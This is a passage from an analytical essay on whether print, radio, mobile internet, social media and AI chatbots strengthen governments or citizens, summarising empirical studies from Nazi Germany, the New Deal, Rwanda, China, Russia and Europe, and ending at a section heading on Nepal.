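Control of print depended heavily on how much territory one authority governed. Charles V banned the reading and possession of Luther's works in 1521, but the ban failed because some of the Holy Roman Empire's many separate governments supported Luther. The liberation view predicts this kind of failure. In Spain, where the Inquisition had royal support, printers hardly ever published the ten leading Protestant authors, as the control view predicts. Determinists can explain why printing spread through most of Europe despite opposition from scribes and other groups, but not why it served such different purposes. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, for example, published more than 40 editions of one approved Catholic prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*.

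Catholic rulers who redirected the press kept most of its practical benefits. They could still print laws and propaganda, and Italy and Spain remained Catholic. The harm came more slowly, as publishers grew cautious and scholarship was lost. Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert (2022), in *The unintended consequences of censorship*, argue that creative people in Germany moved to cities that defied the indexes. They call censorship "a mixed blessing for the Catholic Church". Many rulers might still have accepted these losses, since printers and scholars bore most of them.

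It is much harder to estimate how much the delay hurt the Ottomans. Dittmar's figure of 60% faster growth comes from European cities, where wages were higher and more people could probably read, so it would exaggerate what Istanbul lost. The sultans kept the support of their religious establishment while they needed it most, and the empire lasted until 1922, almost two centuries after Müteferrika's first book. If late printing weakened the empire against European rivals, the damage came too slowly to worry the sultans of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries.

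## Radio: does the medium matter, or who controls it?

Germany offers an unusually good test of whether a medium's political effect comes from the technology or from whoever controls it. Between 1928 and 1933, German radio first avoided politics, then supported the government, and then supported the Nazis. The network grew during those years, but the sharpest change came within a few weeks in early 1933, when control of the programmes passed to Hitler while the transmitters stayed largely the same. If the technology alone determined the effect, radio should have moved votes in the same direction throughout.

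### From concerts to campaign speeches

The state postal company and private investors founded nine regional broadcasting companies in 1923 and 1924. These companies mostly aired concerts, plays, sport, weather and lectures. A 1926 regulation banned political content, and the stations carried nothing about the campaign for the 1928 parliamentary election, in which the Nazis won 2.6% of the vote.

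In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against Germany's First World War reparations. The government campaigned against it on the radio, and from then on the stations carried more and more political news and speeches, nearly all favourable to the government. In the 1930 election campaign, every major party except the Nazis and the Communists got airtime. In the presidential election of spring 1932, only the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, could use the radio, which excluded his main rival, Hitler. The Nazis appeared on the radio three times before the July 1932 parliamentary election, when the chancellor, Franz von Papen, was seeking closer ties with them, but not at all before the November election.

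Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, which gave him control of the radio stations. He had never spoken on the radio before, but he spoke 16 times in the five weeks before the March election. Nazi officials made 28 appearances during that campaign, compared with four in the previous ten years. The political slant of the broadcasts had reversed within days, much as an AI chatbot's can when its owners rewrite its instructions.

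### Predicting who could hear the broadcasts

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) estimates how each change affected the Nazi vote in 958 districts. To estimate where people could hear the radio, it predicts signal strength at each district's centre from the transmitters' position, frequency and power and from the terrain.

Over open ground, a radio signal's power falls roughly with the square of the distance. A 1-kilowatt transmitter 10 kilometres away therefore delivers about as much power as a 100-kilowatt transmitter 100 kilometres away. Hills in between weaken the signal further. The Irregular Terrain Model, a computer program, combines these factors to predict how reception changed as the government added or upgraded transmitters.

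Engineers designed the program for frequencies above 20 megahertz, which include television and FM radio. German stations used much lower frequencies, whose long waves bend round hills more easily, so the predictions are probably rough. Errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Adena and colleagues also had the number of radio subscriptions in each district for April 1931, 1932 and 1933, so they did not have to rely on predictions alone.

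Broadcasters placed transmitters where they would reach the most people, so districts with a good signal tended to be richer and more urban. To allow for this, the study measures how much the vote changed within each district as reception or content changed, which removes the influence of lasting differences between districts, such as religion. It also finds that radio had no effect on outcomes from before the political broadcasts began, which makes it more likely that the broadcasts caused the later effects.

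### What radio did to the Nazi vote

Radio held down the Nazi vote while the government controlled it. The party won 18.2% in September 1930, and Adena and colleagues estimate that it would have won 22.3% without radio during the campaign. That would have put the Nazis close behind the largest party, the Social Democrats, who won 24.5%.

Under Nazi control, the effect reversed. The party won 43.9% in March 1933, but the study estimates that it would have won 41.0% if radio had gone off the air in January. The difference of 2.9 percentage points is about 1.1 million votes, or roughly a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November. Before the Nazis took control, radio had reduced support for the 1929 referendum and increased Hindenburg's vote in 1932. Radio had no effect on Nazi party membership until 1933, when membership began to rise as a result of the broadcasts.

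The reversal rules out some rival explanations. If districts with good reception had just been less attracted to Nazism, they should have stayed that way in March 1933. But in the same five weeks the Nazis also closed opposition newspapers, attacked Social Democratic meetings and arrested Communist leaders. If this repression was heaviest in cities, which also had the best reception, it may account for part of the 2.9 points.

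The estimate may also be too low, for two reasons. The Nazis aimed their campaign mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio, since the monthly fee alone cost an unskilled worker about four hours' pay. And newspapers reported Hitler's speeches in every district, so a comparison between districts cannot detect the effect of that coverage.

### Where propaganda backfired

Once the Nazis had banned all other parties, elections revealed little about what Germans thought. Adena and colleagues therefore studied other signs of support for the regime. They counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938, and Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942, most of whom other Germans had denounced. On average, exposure to Nazi radio increased both numbers.

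The effect depended heavily on what a town's inhabitants already believed. The study measured this by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, when many Europeans blamed Jews for the plague, and by how many voted for an extreme nationalist party in 1924. Nazi radio had the largest effect in towns with a history of antisemitism. In towns with a sizable Jewish community but no such history, radio reduced the number of both letters and deportations.

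The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth had already found that towns where Jews were attacked in the fourteenth century were more antisemitic in the twentieth. Medieval massacres are therefore a usable but rough measure of opinion in the 1930s. The 1924 vote is closer in time, though it reflects views on much besides Jews.

A listener's own experience could explain why the propaganda failed. Suppose a woman has bought bread from a Jewish baker for 20 years, and she hears a radio announcer say that Jews are conspiring against Germany. She may decide that the government is lying and become less willing to help it. A neighbour who has always distrusted the baker will take the same broadcast as confirmation.

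Propaganda can change what people believe, or it can signal to people who already hate a group that nobody will punish them for acting on it. Adena and colleagues point out that such a signal should not make hostile acts rarer anywhere, so at least part of the effect they found must have come from changing people's minds. Deportations might instead have fallen because some Jewish families heard the radio and emigrated sooner, but that wouldn't explain why people wrote fewer letters to *Der Stürmer*.

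The backlash gave Jews limited protection. Letters and denunciations depended on ordinary people, but the police could deport Jews even from a town where most people disapproved.

### Hitler's appointment and the role of elites

The Nazis had almost no access to radio until Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, yet that August Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, declared that they could not have taken power without it. He had an obvious interest in saying so. After the July 1932 election, the Nazis were the largest party, with 37.3% of the vote, but Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor. In November their share fell to 33.1%. Hitler got the post two months later through negotiations between Hindenburg and Papen, who hoped to control the Nazis by bringing them into government.

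Nazi broadcasts therefore cannot explain Hitler's appointment, but votes still affected the bargain. A third of voters supported his party, which made him a useful partner for conservatives with little support of their own. Government radio had probably weakened his position by reducing his party's vote. Adena and colleagues suggest that if the Nazis had won four more percentage points of the vote in 1930, they might already have had some influence over the choice of chancellor.

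The broadcasts after January were not decisive by themselves either. The Enabling Act of March 1933 gave Hitler's dictatorship its legal basis by letting his government make laws without parliament. It needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94. With 2.9 percentage points less of the vote, the Nazis would have had about 19 fewer of the 647 seats. Even if opponents of the act had held all 19, it would have passed by 425 to 113. The support of the Catholic Centre Party mattered much more, as did the arrests and threats that kept Communist members away.

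This history supports the view that elites decide what a technology does, since a few politicians chose who could broadcast, and radio's effect reversed when control changed hands. But those politicians did not get what they wanted. Pro-government radio did not stop the Nazis from growing more than tenfold in four years. The Nazis had their own rallies, posters and newspapers, and millions of Germans blamed the government for the Depression. In 1932 Papen's government put the regional broadcasters under the Interior Ministry and set aside a daily hour for ministers to defend its policies, so Hitler inherited a centrally controlled radio system when he took office.

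The Nazis then tried to reach more listeners. Goebbels ordered the mass production of a cheap radio, and the government exempted more people from the fee. The share of German households with a set rose from 33% in 1934 to 65% in 1938. In the United States, around 80% of households had one by 1940 without any such programme, so much of the German growth would probably have happened under a different government.

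### Radio and relief money in the United States

American radio was mostly privately owned, and neither main party could keep the other off the air. The two parties spent nearly $5 million on radio campaigns in the 1932 presidential election. In *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, the economist David Strömberg (2004) tested whether radio changed what voters received from government.

He studied one of the largest relief programmes of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. The programme distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935 and reached about 16% of Americans at its peak. The federal government gave the money to state governors, who divided it among their counties and so could favour some over others.

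A governor who wants to be re-elected gains few votes by helping people who don't know the help came from him. Suppose two counties each have 10,000 voters, and an extra $10,000 of relief wins over 2% of those who learn that the governor sent it. In the county with many radios, 6,000 voters find out and the governor gains 120 votes. In the county with few, only 2,000 find out and he gains 40. He can therefore win votes by moving money from the second county to the first.

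The share of households with a radio ranged from less than 1% in some counties to 78% in others. Strömberg found that counties with more radios received more relief, after he adjusted for unemployment, income, education and other differences. *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (1999), an earlier version of the study, estimated that an increase of 18 percentage points in radio ownership (one standard deviation) raised relief spending by 11%, compared with 9% in the 2004 version.

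Richer people were more likely to own a radio, but this should have made the effect look smaller, because governors sent less relief to rich counties. A greater danger is that people who cared about politics both bought radios and put more pressure on their governor. Strömberg therefore used woodland and ground conductivity, which affect radio reception, as instruments, and the results held. These features may also have affected how badly farms suffered in the Depression, which would undermine the method, although he adjusted for the value of crops and farm buildings.

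Rural voters gained the most. Delivering a daily newspaper to a remote farm was expensive, whereas a broadcast cost no more to send there than to a house in town. Strömberg estimated in 1999 that radio increased the relief going to a rural county by 20% relative to an otherwise identical urban one. Radio also increased turnout, especially in the countryside. The estimated effect on relief was larger when he left out the Southern states and Washington, where one party usually won easily and governors had less reason to compete for votes.

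Nobody seems to have planned this shift towards rural voters. Broadcasters wanted audiences to sell to advertisers, and governors wanted votes. This is good evidence for the weaker form of technological determinism, because a cheaper way to reach farms changed what politicians did without any decision to give farmers more power. However, the effect depended on competitive elections, which were a product of politics. The gain also came partly at other voters' expense. The study compares counties that shared a state's budget, so it shows that voters with radios did better than voters without them, but it doesn't show that governors gave up power to voters as a whole.

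### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority, in about 100 days. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station allied with the Hutu-led government, encouraged the killing. The Journalist's Resource reports that Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, said in 2004 that the country's hate media had "played an instrumental role in laying the groundwork for genocide".

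*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how large that role was by comparing villages that could receive RTLM with those that could not. The station had two transmitters, and Rwanda's hills blocked the signal in many places. According to an early draft, summarised in *Don't believe in propaganda?* (Blattman, 2010), full coverage of a village raised violence by civilians by 65% and organised violence by 77%, compared with no coverage. The published study attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the station.

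A station can have a large effect on the villages it reaches but be responsible for a much smaller share of perpetrators nationwide. Suppose that 20 of 100 similar villages have full coverage, the others have none, and each would have 100 perpetrators without the station. If coverage raises the number by 65%, the 20 villages have 3,300 perpetrators and the other 80 have 8,000. The station is responsible for 1,300 of the 11,300 perpetrators, or about 12%.

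The broadcasts also affected villages that could not receive them. *Propaganda and Conflict* estimates that they caused more militia violence by drawing in people from neighbouring villages than by influencing people in the villages with reception. This makes their total effect harder to estimate, because a village where a hill blocked the signal is not a reliable comparison if its inhabitants copied or joined their neighbours.

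Critics object that the study measures where people could receive RTLM, not whether they listened. Many rural Rwandans had no radio, and others may have preferred another station. If few people in the villages with good reception listened, RTLM is unlikely to have caused a large difference in violence, and something else about those villages may explain it. Militias might have reached them more easily, since the hills that blocked the signal elsewhere also made travel harder. Yanagizawa-Drott could adjust only for differences he had measured, such as distance to a road. Better evidence of what villagers listened to would help settle the question.

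Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* discusses a broader argument by the political scientist Scott Straus, that what the station broadcast mattered only because of the wider violence around it. Rwanda was in a civil war, someone had just shot down the president's plane and killed him, and soldiers and militias were already killing people. Villages with and without reception shared these conditions, so comparing them cannot test Straus's argument. The 10% estimate may be right for Rwanda in 1994 and still be a poor guide to what the same broadcasts would do in a country at peace.

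## Internet access: does it weaken those in power?

On the liberation view, rulers should lose support as internet access spreads. Mobile internet offers a good test of this because it reached most of the world within about a decade but arrived in different regions at different times. Third-generation (3G) networks were the first to let people browse freely and watch videos on a phone. The world had about four mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people in 2007 and 70 by 2018.

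### Confidence in government in 116 countries

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup polls of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Gallup asked them whether they had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread in government.

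The study compares changes in opinion between regions that gained coverage early and regions that gained it later. On average, going from no coverage to full coverage lowered confidence in the national government by 6.3 percentage points. Coverage in the average region grew by 39 points over the decade, which lowered confidence by about 2.5 points from an average of 51%. The share of people who thought their government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points from 77%.

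Phone companies might have expanded fastest in regions already losing faith in the government, so Guriev and colleagues looked at 452 regions where 3G coverage jumped by more than 50 percentage points in a single year. Approval of the government was steady before the jump and fell right after it. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but very little of the web, did not reduce approval, though they helped people organise protests in Africa. 3G also did not change people's confidence in the local police, whose work they can see for themselves. Both results suggest that opinion changed because of what people saw online.

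Lightning provided another check. Strikes cause power surges that damage mobile equipment, so 3G spread more slowly where lightning was frequent, especially in poorer countries, where companies were less able to afford protection. An analysis using lightning as an instrument also found that 3G lowered government approval, but its estimate of the effect in poorer countries was about 2.5 times as large as the one from the ordinary comparison.

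An effect that large is hard to take literally, because if only people with a connected phone saw criticism of the government, the criticism would have had to change the minds of more than 100% of those it could have persuaded. Phone owners may have passed on what they saw to many others, as Guriev and colleagues think. Lightning may also have affected approval in another way, perhaps by slowing the spread of other electronics. The instrument is therefore better evidence that 3G reduced approval than of the size of the reduction.

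Online news can reach people who are not online. In March 2017 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny posted a 50-minute film on YouTube that accused the prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, of corruption. Russian television did not mention it. Two weeks later, 4.5% of respondents in a national survey had watched the film and another 15.4% had heard of it. Nearly one in ten of those who had never used the internet knew of it. Medvedev's approval rating fell by 10 points in a month and never recovered, but this did little to weaken him while President Vladimir Putin supported him, and he kept his job until Putin replaced him in January 2020.

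### Censorship and corruption

Where governments censored the internet, 3G had no effect on approval. It still brought more households online in those countries, so the difference was probably in what they could read online. Approval fell most where governments controlled newspapers and television but left the internet open, because phones then gave people news they could not get elsewhere. This strongly supports the liberation view, which would be much weaker if access had hurt only governments that already faced a free press. But the control view correctly predicts that a government could prevent the damage by censoring the internet too.

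The comparison between censored and open countries is weaker evidence than the comparison between regions, because governments that censor the internet differ from others in many ways. The result held after Guriev and colleagues allowed for income, continent and level of democracy. People in censored countries might also hide their opinions from pollsters, in which case a real loss of confidence would not show up in the polls.

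Better information can also help a government. If people believe that one minister in five takes bribes, accurate news on their phones should lower support for the government where the true figure is two in five, and raise it where the true figure is one in 20. The polls fit this pattern. 3G raised approval of the government in the eight least corrupt countries (Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom). But the effect was zero when the group also included the next six countries, down to the United States in 14th place.

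Guriev and colleagues also tested whether people were learning about real corruption. They used an index of how much space the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, gave to corruption in its reports on each country. When the index rose by one standard deviation, the share of people who thought their government was clean fell by 2.9 percentage points in regions with full 3G coverage and barely changed in regions with none. At least part of the lost confidence was therefore a response to actual misconduct, though false stories may also have spread by phone, and the study had no data to measure their effect.

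### Who gained votes in Europe

Votes are a better measure of power than poll answers, so Guriev and colleagues also studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European countries between 2007 and 2018. Over about a decade, the share of residents with internet coverage in the average district rose from 37% to 90%. They estimate that this increase reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points, from an average of 30%. Populist parties, which claim to defend ordinary people against a self-serving elite, gained 4.6 points on the right and 3.6 on the left. Other opposition parties, including the Greens, gained nothing.

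Part of the populists' gain came from other people staying home, since 3G also reduced turnout by about two points. Suppose 700 people vote in a district and 182 of them (26%) choose a populist party. If 20 supporters of other parties don't vote next time, the populists' share rises to 26.8% with no added votes. But some people did switch, because support for populists of every kind still rose by 2.5 points as a share of all registered voters.

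The European results are less secure than the worldwide ones. Lightning does not predict where 3G spread in Europe, so the study cannot use it as an instrument there. In the Gallup polls, 3G lowered approval only among rural Europeans and had almost no effect on Europeans as a whole, which makes a loss of nearly five points for governing parties somewhat surprising. During the same years, Europe had a financial crisis and large numbers of refugees arrived. The study adjusts for unemployment and other economic conditions, but Guriev and colleagues accept that 3G may have arrived just as populist messages were becoming more attractive for other reasons.

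Learning that the government was corrupt does not fully explain these results, because it should have helped every opposition party. Populists may have gained more because their messages are short and blame somebody else, which suits social media better than the Greens' request that voters make sacrifices to protect the planet. Populists also had more to gain from bypassing the established press. But 3G reduced the vote for populist governments too, which fits Gurri's claim that digital media turn the public against whoever is in charge.

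FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* concludes that the findings fit both hopeful and pessimistic accounts of the internet. Citizens learned about real corruption and voted against those in power, as the liberation view predicts. But their votes went to one kind of politician, some of whom spread falsehoods, and fewer people took part. The control view explains why censoring governments avoided losing support, but not why so many others lost it despite controlling the press. Confidence fell by similar amounts in democracies and elsewhere, whereas the amplification view predicts a larger effect where citizens can act on what they learn. However, only voters in competitive elections could easily turn disappointment into a change of government.

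### Free access to uncensored news in Beijing

Censorship might also work without blocking everything, if few people look for what it hides. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with university students in Beijing. China blocks many foreign websites, including those of the BBC and The New York Times, but people can reach them with software that hides which sites they visit. When the experiment began in late 2015, this software was easy to find and no Chinese law explicitly regulated its use. Still, only about 3% of the country's internet users regularly paid for it.

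Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students, set aside the 331 who already used software to bypass China's internet censorship, and gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to it. Only 55% of the students who were given just the subscription activated it. By comparison, 86% of the students who won a free account with a video service activated that account within a week. Fewer than 5% of the software's active users regularly visited foreign news sites. Most spent their time on Google, YouTube and social media.

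Some students also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, they received newsletters describing blocked news sites, which made little difference. They then received four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times, and a correct answer earned $2.50. Students who had activated the software began to spend an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. Their reading time was more than double its usual level in the week that news broke of the Panama Papers, a leak about secret offshore companies.

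Chen and Yang think the students had not read foreign news before because they underestimated how much they would learn from it. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. Fear of punishment seems a less likely explanation, since $10 over two months would hardly have persuaded so many students to take the risk. Those who received both the software and the encouragement came to trust foreign outlets more, and about 23% of them paid to renew their subscriptions, though habit could also explain why they continued.

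Reading uncensored foreign news lowered the students' trust in the central government by 1.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with students who had not read it. The readers also expected China's economic growth to be 0.9 percentage points lower. The share planning to apply to a foreign graduate school rose by 13.5 percentage points from 21%. But the readers were no more likely to report taking part in protests. Students who lose confidence in the system and prepare to leave it pose little threat to a government unless many people do the same.

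The experiment also gives some reason to believe what people tell pollsters in China. Chen and Yang asked half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government, and 68.9% said no. They asked the other half in a way that concealed each person's answer, and estimated that 69.7% did not completely trust it. The students attended two Beijing universities, one of them among the most liberal in the country, so other people may be more cautious in their answers.

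News spread slowly from students who read foreign news to their roommates. When one of these students knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. If 50 of 1,000 students read foreign news and each has three roommates who do not, only about 19 of those 150 roommates will learn of an event from them, even if all 50 know about it. In Chen and Yang's model, giving everyone free software would leave most students uninformed, but if all of them also received the encouragement, the news would eventually reach every student. A government can therefore tolerate some gaps in its censorship as long as few people want to use them.

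This can be reconciled with the 3G study, in which access alone changed opinions. In a country with an open internet, criticism of the government appears in the local language and on the sites where people already talk to friends. The students in Beijing had to look for it on a foreign site, while the Chinese sites they used every day were still censored.

### What people learn from AI chatbots

An AI chatbot removes some of that effort, because a person can ask a question without knowing which site has the answer. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 people just after the British general election of July 2024. They found that 32% of chatbot users, or up to 13% of eligible voters, had asked one about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks. Most of them thought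 the answers were accurate.

The experiments that Page cites come from the same paper and had 2,858 participants. In the main one, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person then researched two of the four subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points in the chatbot group and 0.08 in the search group, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10, respectively. The chatbot users also finished slightly sooner. The results were similar even when the researchers instructed a chatbot to persuade people.

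Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the two methods work equally well, but their data suggest that one may be slightly better than the other. In their statistical model, researching a subject improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26, and using a chatbot added 0.02. The plausible range for that added amount, −0.09 to 0.13, is wider than the ±0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The chatbots were 2024 models, most of which couldn't search the web, so they are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

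The experiment resembles the Beijing quizzes more than free access, because the researchers asked participants to look into politics. Without such a request, people mostly want practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that requests for information, writing and work with documents made up 89.5% of what users asked in political conversations with AI. Many of these conversations were about official paperwork and public services. Help with a letter to a tax office can strengthen someone's position against an official, but it will not reveal corruption in government.

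Learning the truth may not change a vote either. FREE Policy Briefs describes an experiment in which fact-checks of populist politicians' false claims corrected people's beliefs but did not change how they intended to vote. Many supporters knew that the politician had misrepresented the facts but still preferred the policies. This weakens Page's hope that voters with AI agents will make politicians more honest, since a politician who loses no votes by lying has less reason to stop. Fact-checks did make people much less willing to share the claims, so they might still limit the spread of falsehoods.

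Monitoring software can do the searching that most citizens never will. Page gives the example of Rosie, a Brazilian program that searches politicians' expenses as part of the project Operação Serenata de Amor. Like DOZORRO in Ukraine, it needs public records and somebody willing to act on what it finds. An unusually expensive lunch may have an innocent explanation, so a person has to check before making an accusation.

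### State censorship in AI models

Mobile internet weakened governments by giving people information that those governments did not control. AI chatbots may do this less well, because they are trained on huge collections of web text that include state propaganda. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) searched the Chinese-language part of one such collection for passages from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so an AI company that filtered out those sites would miss most of the copied text.

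Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving a small model extra training on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. This is good evidence of a causal effect in a small model, but nobody outside the large AI companies knows exactly what their models were trained on. They also found that GPT-3.5, a commercial model, gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

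The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. The less free a country's media were, the more favourably commercial models described its government in that language. This comparison cannot prove that state media are responsible, because people in countries with less free media may write more favourably about their rulers for other reasons, including fear or patriotism. The pattern can also arise without anyone planning it, and Fortune (2026) reported that the evidence did not show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American companies' models.

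China controls its own companies' models more directly. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to pass a security assessment before releasing them to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, the refusal rate was about 60% for BaiChuan, 36% for DeepSeek and 32% for Baidu's Ernie Bot. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

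Chinese training text explains only part of this gap. Each model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and foreign models was much larger. That difference shrank on less sensitive subjects, which suggests that the companies had restricted particular topics. A version of ChatGLM released before the rules took effect refused only 10% of the questions. Pan and Xu caution that they could observe the models but not vary the rules, so they cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Still, political control of the companies explains the refusals better than the technology does, since foreign models of the same general kind answered nearly all of the same questions.

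Censorship enters AI models by two routes, which affect different people. Chinese rules apply to Chinese companies, so a user abroad can choose another chatbot. But state media in the training text can influence a model from any country, including one chosen to avoid censorship. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested and warns that the bias could reach Chinese speakers living abroad.

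Speakers of smaller languages may be the most exposed to state influence, because a government can more easily supply a large share of what exists online in their language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million articles from state media, estimates that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China. People who read only Uyghur also cannot compare a chatbot's answers with those it gives to the same questions in English, as readers of both languages can.

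## Protest and surveillance: who gains more from digital tools?

People can lose confidence in a government without organising against it. Phones and social networks make opposition easier to organise, but they also help the police identify the organisers. Economists have measured both effects, though mostly in different countries.

### Mobile phones and protest in Africa

Manacorda and Tesei (2020) tested Diamond's idea across all of Africa with data from 1998 to 2012, in a paper that shares his title, *Liberation Technology*. Most mobile networks there were still 2G, and because many countries had almost no landlines, a mobile was often the first phone people could use. The study combined detailed maps of signal coverage with counts of protests that software had extracted from news reports. It also introduced the lightning instrument that Guriev and colleagues later applied to 3G.

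Phones increased protest when the economy was doing badly and had no effect in good times. When economic growth fell by one standard deviation, or about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. The effect was strongest in cities, in countries that were not democracies, and where the government controlled the traditional media. This fits the liberation view, except that the phones did not give people a reason to protest.

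The effect probably isn't just a result of reporters being more likely to hear about a protest where somebody can phone them. That should have made protests look more common in good times too, and Manacorda and Tesei found similar results in a survey that asked Africans whether they had protested. They estimate that about half of the effect came from better information and half from easier coordination.

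These phones increased protest even though, as the 3G study found, they did not reduce approval of governments. Both can happen because, as Guriev and colleagues point out, polls measure the opinion of the majority, whereas a motivated minority often organises protests. Suppose 200 of a town's 10,000 adults protest during a recession, and phones raise the number by 23%, to 246. The extra 46 are less than half a percent of the adults, too few for a poll to detect.

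### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

In December 2011, people in many Russian cities protested against fraud in that month's parliamentary election. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) tested whether VK, the country's most popular social network, had helped them organise. Cities where many people used VK might have protested more anyway, because their residents were younger or better educated, so the study needed an instrument, meaning a factor that affected VK use but could influence protests only through it.

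VK had more users in some cities than in others partly because of how it began. Pavel Durov launched the network in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited students there to join. They told friends and relatives at home, so VK gained users early in their home towns, and those towns stayed ahead for years. Suppose two similar cities each sent 20 students to the university over a decade, but one sent 15 of them around the same time as Durov and the other sent 15 several years later. Both have the same ties to the university, but the first should have more VK users. The study therefore compared cities by how many students they sent around the same time as Durov, after adjusting for the numbers they sent earlier and later.

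A 10% increase in a city's VK users was originally estimated to raise the chance of a protest there by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before the network existed, including in the last years of the Soviet Union.

*Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023) reports that 58 of the study's 625 cities had the wrong coordinates, so the study had adjusted for incorrect distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the coordinates fixed, the instrument no longer predicted where people used VK. The corrigendum attributes this to the model's inability to separate the effects of the two distances, since a Russian city far from Moscow is usually far from Saint Petersburg too. When driving distances were used instead, the instrument predicted VK use again, and a 10% increase in users raised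 the chance of a protest by 4.3 percentage points.

This explanation is plausible, since adjusting for only one of the two distances also gave similar results. Cities that had sent more students in Durov's years also had more protests in every version, so the mistake mainly affects how certain it is that VK was the reason. The size of the effect is much less certain. The corrected range is 1.6 to 11.6 points, and an ordinary comparison of cities, without the instrument, gives only about half a point.

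VK does not seem to have worked by turning people against the government. In the original study, cities with more users gave more votes to Vladimir Putin and his party, though this result is fragile. After the correction, the estimated gain for Putin in 2012 from a 10% increase in users fell from about 1.5 points to 1.0, with a range that begins just above zero, and the ordinary comparison suggests a small loss. But neither version shows the large fall in support we would expect if VK had caused protests by spreading criticism.

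There is better evidence that VK increased protest by helping people coordinate than by informing them. VK had a larger effect on protest in bigger cities, and it had an effect only once enough people used it, as Granovetter's threshold model would predict. Enikolopov and colleagues also found fewer protests in large cities whose residents were divided between VK and Facebook. Users discussed the election fraud on both networks, so people on either could learn about it, but they could not easily organise with friends on the other.

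The protests did not bring down the government. Putin won the presidential election in March 2012, and new laws soon raised the fines for illegal demonstrations. VK had helped protesters while its owner, Durov, was willing to protect them. He had refused a request from the security service to close opposition groups on the site, but by 2014 he had lost control of the company to businessmen close to the Kremlin and left Russia.

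### Why fast protests may be weak

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci offers an explanation for such failures in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). She agrees that digital tools help people gather, but argues that they also let movements skip work that used to make them stronger. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, food and sound equipment, and in the process learned to make decisions together and settle disputes. The march was also a warning to politicians that its organisers could probably do other difficult things, such as win elections.

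A crowd that forms online in a few days may be just as large, but its members have had little practice working together. If the government offers to negotiate, nobody has the authority to accept. If the police change their methods, the protesters may keep repeating whatever worked at first, which Tufekci calls "tactical freeze". She saw this during the 2013 protests over Istanbul's Gezi Park, where the participants had no agreed way to choose representatives or decide when to leave.

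The recent record of mass protest is consistent with her argument. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 65% in the 1990s. But governments had also become better at dealing with protest, and the easiest dictatorships to overthrow may already have fallen.

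Defenders of loosely organised protest reply that leaders are easy to arrest. They can also point to Hong Kong in 2019, where protesters used online forums and polls to keep choosing new tactics for months, and got the city's government to withdraw the extradition bill that had started the protests. China then imposed a national security law in 2020, and the police arrested many of the city's best-known activists. A stronger organisation might not have prevented that, because the protesters had no power over the government in Beijing.

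### Nepal and the youth protests of 2025

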